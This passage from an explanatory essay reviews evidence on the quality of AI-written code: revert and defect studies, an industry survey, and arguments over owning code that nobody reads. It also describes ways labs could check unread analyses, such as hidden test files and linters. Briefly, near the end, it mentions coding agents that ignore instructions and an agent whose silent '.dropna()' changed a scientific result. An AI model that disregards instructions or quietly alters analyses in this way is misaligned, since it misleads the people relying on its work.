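Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 changes that five AI tools had made to 6,299 public projects. They found the changes through labels that the tools leave in a project's history. They used *static analysis*, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, to check the code before and after each change. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. The analysis found 484,366 problems in all, but 89.3% were "code smells" such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real.

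The tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more errors and security problems than they removed. Of all the problems they introduced, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The study had no human-written changes for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, did make that comparison, with 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan looked for signs that a project had reverted a change within 90 days:

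| Who wrote the change | Reverted within 90 days | Typical size in lines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Agents' changes were also less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern (2.9%, compared with 4.6%), but Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, perhaps because its changes were much longer. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI-written code is generally worse. But people choose which tasks to give agents, and every agent in the study is now old.

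The revert rates are also rough. Kraishan searched for later changes to the same file whose descriptions mentioned a revert, but some of those may have undone somebody else's work. That might be one reason the rates are so much higher than Vercel's 1.7%. An early version of one security detector also flagged ordinary import lines as flaws, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan noticed and corrected the error.

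Both studies measure AI-written code after whatever review it happened to get. Kraishan notes that code from Codex and Devin typically got one or two quick human reviews. Because neither study compares read code with unread code, they don't show what would happen if those reviews stopped.

Ninety days may also be too short. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argues that badly organised code takes months or years to cause trouble, so there is no quick measurement for training a model to avoid it. Reviewers may not notice the problem either. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found a mismatch between how repetitive AI-written code was and how reviewers felt about it.

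*What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes one programmer's experience with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The agent commonly wrote two to three times as much code as necessary. In one session, producing a few hundred lines took half an hour, and shortening and simplifying them took four hours. This matters less for a script that a scientist will run once, but laboratories often keep using a script for years after it has served its original purpose.

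### Owning code without reading it

Osmani, who discloses helping to build a coding tool, stopped advising people to read every line and now advises that someone own each decision to ship. In Osmani's own work, that person also decides whether a change needs a careful manual review. How quickly an industry can stop reading machine-generated work depends on how difficult and expensive it is to check work that nobody read and to undo any failure the checks miss.

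Osmani also doubts that reading code worked as well as people remember. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and most of those bugs had already got past careful people. But reviewers did more than find bugs. When Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013, only 14% were about defects, and many of the others shared knowledge or suggested a better approach. A team that replaces its reviewers with a bug-finding model could lose those other comments without its revert rate changing.

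Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, thinks far less code can go unread. The essay allows four cases:

- software that someone writes for personal use
- prototypes that test whether an idea works
- throwaway automation, where the budget only allows for checking the results
- cyberattacks, where the attacker wants to cause damage

The first three can tolerate mistakes, and in the last the victim bears the risk. Ewerlöf wants people to understand the code wherever a mistake could cost money, kill someone or have legal consequences, which covers most software that companies pay engineers to write. How closely they examine the code should depend on how many people a failure would affect, how well the system contains it, and how soon someone would notice.

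Osmani and Ewerlöf both want a person to be accountable and think the depth of review should vary with the risk. They mainly disagree about whether someone can take responsibility for code they don't understand. Ewerlöf says they can't, but managers have long answered for code they couldn't read, and drivers answer for cars they couldn't repair. They can because they have other evidence that the code or the car works, which is close to Osmani's condition. Ewerlöf's argument is stronger when something fails and someone has to work out why.

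Shavit expects that option to disappear. In the MIT CSAIL essay, he writes that people will be able to look inside AI-written programs only "at great expense", and may not learn much. He thinks this is tolerable because the AI system that wrote the code can always analyse or modify it later, so nobody needs to write comments or choose clear names. OpenAI's experience suggests that he is at least partly wrong about structure. Few people read its team's code, yet the team needed strict layers, up-to-date documentation and constant tidying so that the agents could keep working. Future models may need less of this, but so far agents seem to benefit from orderly code much as people do.

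Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, takes a position between these two. Huntley shows a deliberately confusing Haskell function, then a language model's explanation that it puts a string's letters in alphabetical order. The explanation is nearly right, but given "aB" the function returns "Ba", because computers number capital letters before small ones. Someone sorting a list of species codes might care about this and wouldn't learn it from the explanation.

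### What people say about checking

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. They reported that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully understand it. According to the survey, engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and 79% of the leaders said that releases were no faster than before AI.

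Of the leaders surveyed, 81% reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. This may be less bad than it sounds, because the figure counts companies rather than changes. If each company had made 1,000 AI-assisted changes in that time, one incident per 600 changes would be enough for 81% of them to have at least one. The survey also has no comparable figure for human-written code, and large companies had outages before AI. The leaders had to decide for themselves what counted as "linked", and the dispute at Amazon shows that even people with access to the records may disagree about that.

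The 35% figure is a manager's estimate of what other people understand. Managers can't easily know this, and the engineers might not know either, given how overconfident programmers were about AI-written assertions. Ewerlöf suspects that people who don't read the output are the most confident. If so, a survey of trust would partly measure how little of the output people had read.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. Such widespread use isn't evidence of trust, because someone who uses a tool every day may still check everything it produces.

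Records of people's behavior avoid some of these problems. Before its trial, Vercel found that reviewers had approved 18% of changes in under five minutes. Once review of low-risk changes became optional, engineers still had 43% of them reviewed, and 70% of those reviews contained no comments. More than half of the low-risk changes therefore went in without review by another person, although engineers could have requested one. That is a fairly direct measure of trust, but only at one company and for changes that a classifier had already labeled safe. It doesn't show how carefully reviewers read, because they may approve a change without comment after studying it for an hour or just glancing at it.

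None of these figures covers scientists, and there is little reason to assume that scientists behave like software engineers. Scientists have had less practice in learning when to be suspicious, because one who publishes a wrong slope may never hear about it, while an engineer whose change breaks a website is likely to hear the same day.

### Without a crash to warn anyone

Most of the companies' evidence consists of reverts, rollbacks and incidents, all of which require somebody to notice a failure. The chemists' NMR script would have done very well on these measures for years. A laboratory that left agents' analyses unread and counted complaints could easily conclude that the analyses were nearly perfect.

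Sorting changes by risk is also harder in research. RADAR's language model treats "defensive programming" (code that protects a program from bad input) as a sign that a change is safe. That is usually true for a website, but an agent that adds `.dropna()` because a script crashed on a blank cell is arguably programming defensively too, and that line changed the botanist's answer. Vercel's classifier might do better because it treats data integrity as high-risk, but in a data analysis that category could include almost every line.

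StrongDM's scenarios carry over to research much better. A research group could keep a set of data files with known answers where the agents can't see them, and run every new analysis on those files before using it on real data. This would turn the botanist's made-up file into a permanent test, as long as someone other than the coding agent chose the answers. The group could also keep a 60-day record like Meta's for an analysis it runs often, counting failures on the hidden files instead of complaints.

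Linters like OpenAI's could help when agents ignore instructions. A laboratory could have a linter reject any script that discards rows without printing how many it discarded, with an error message explaining what to add. The botanist would then see the number of missing days next to the slope. Someone would have to think of the rule first, but the linter would apply it to every script, whether or not anyone read the code.

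Research differs most from these companies in how much harder it is to undo a mistake. Intercom's code is in use an average of 12 minutes after it merges, and the engineer watching it can remove it almost as quickly. By Osmani's reasoning, that ease is a large part of what makes it sensible to leave code unread. By contrast, other researchers had been citing the NMR paper for years by the time the journal corrected it.
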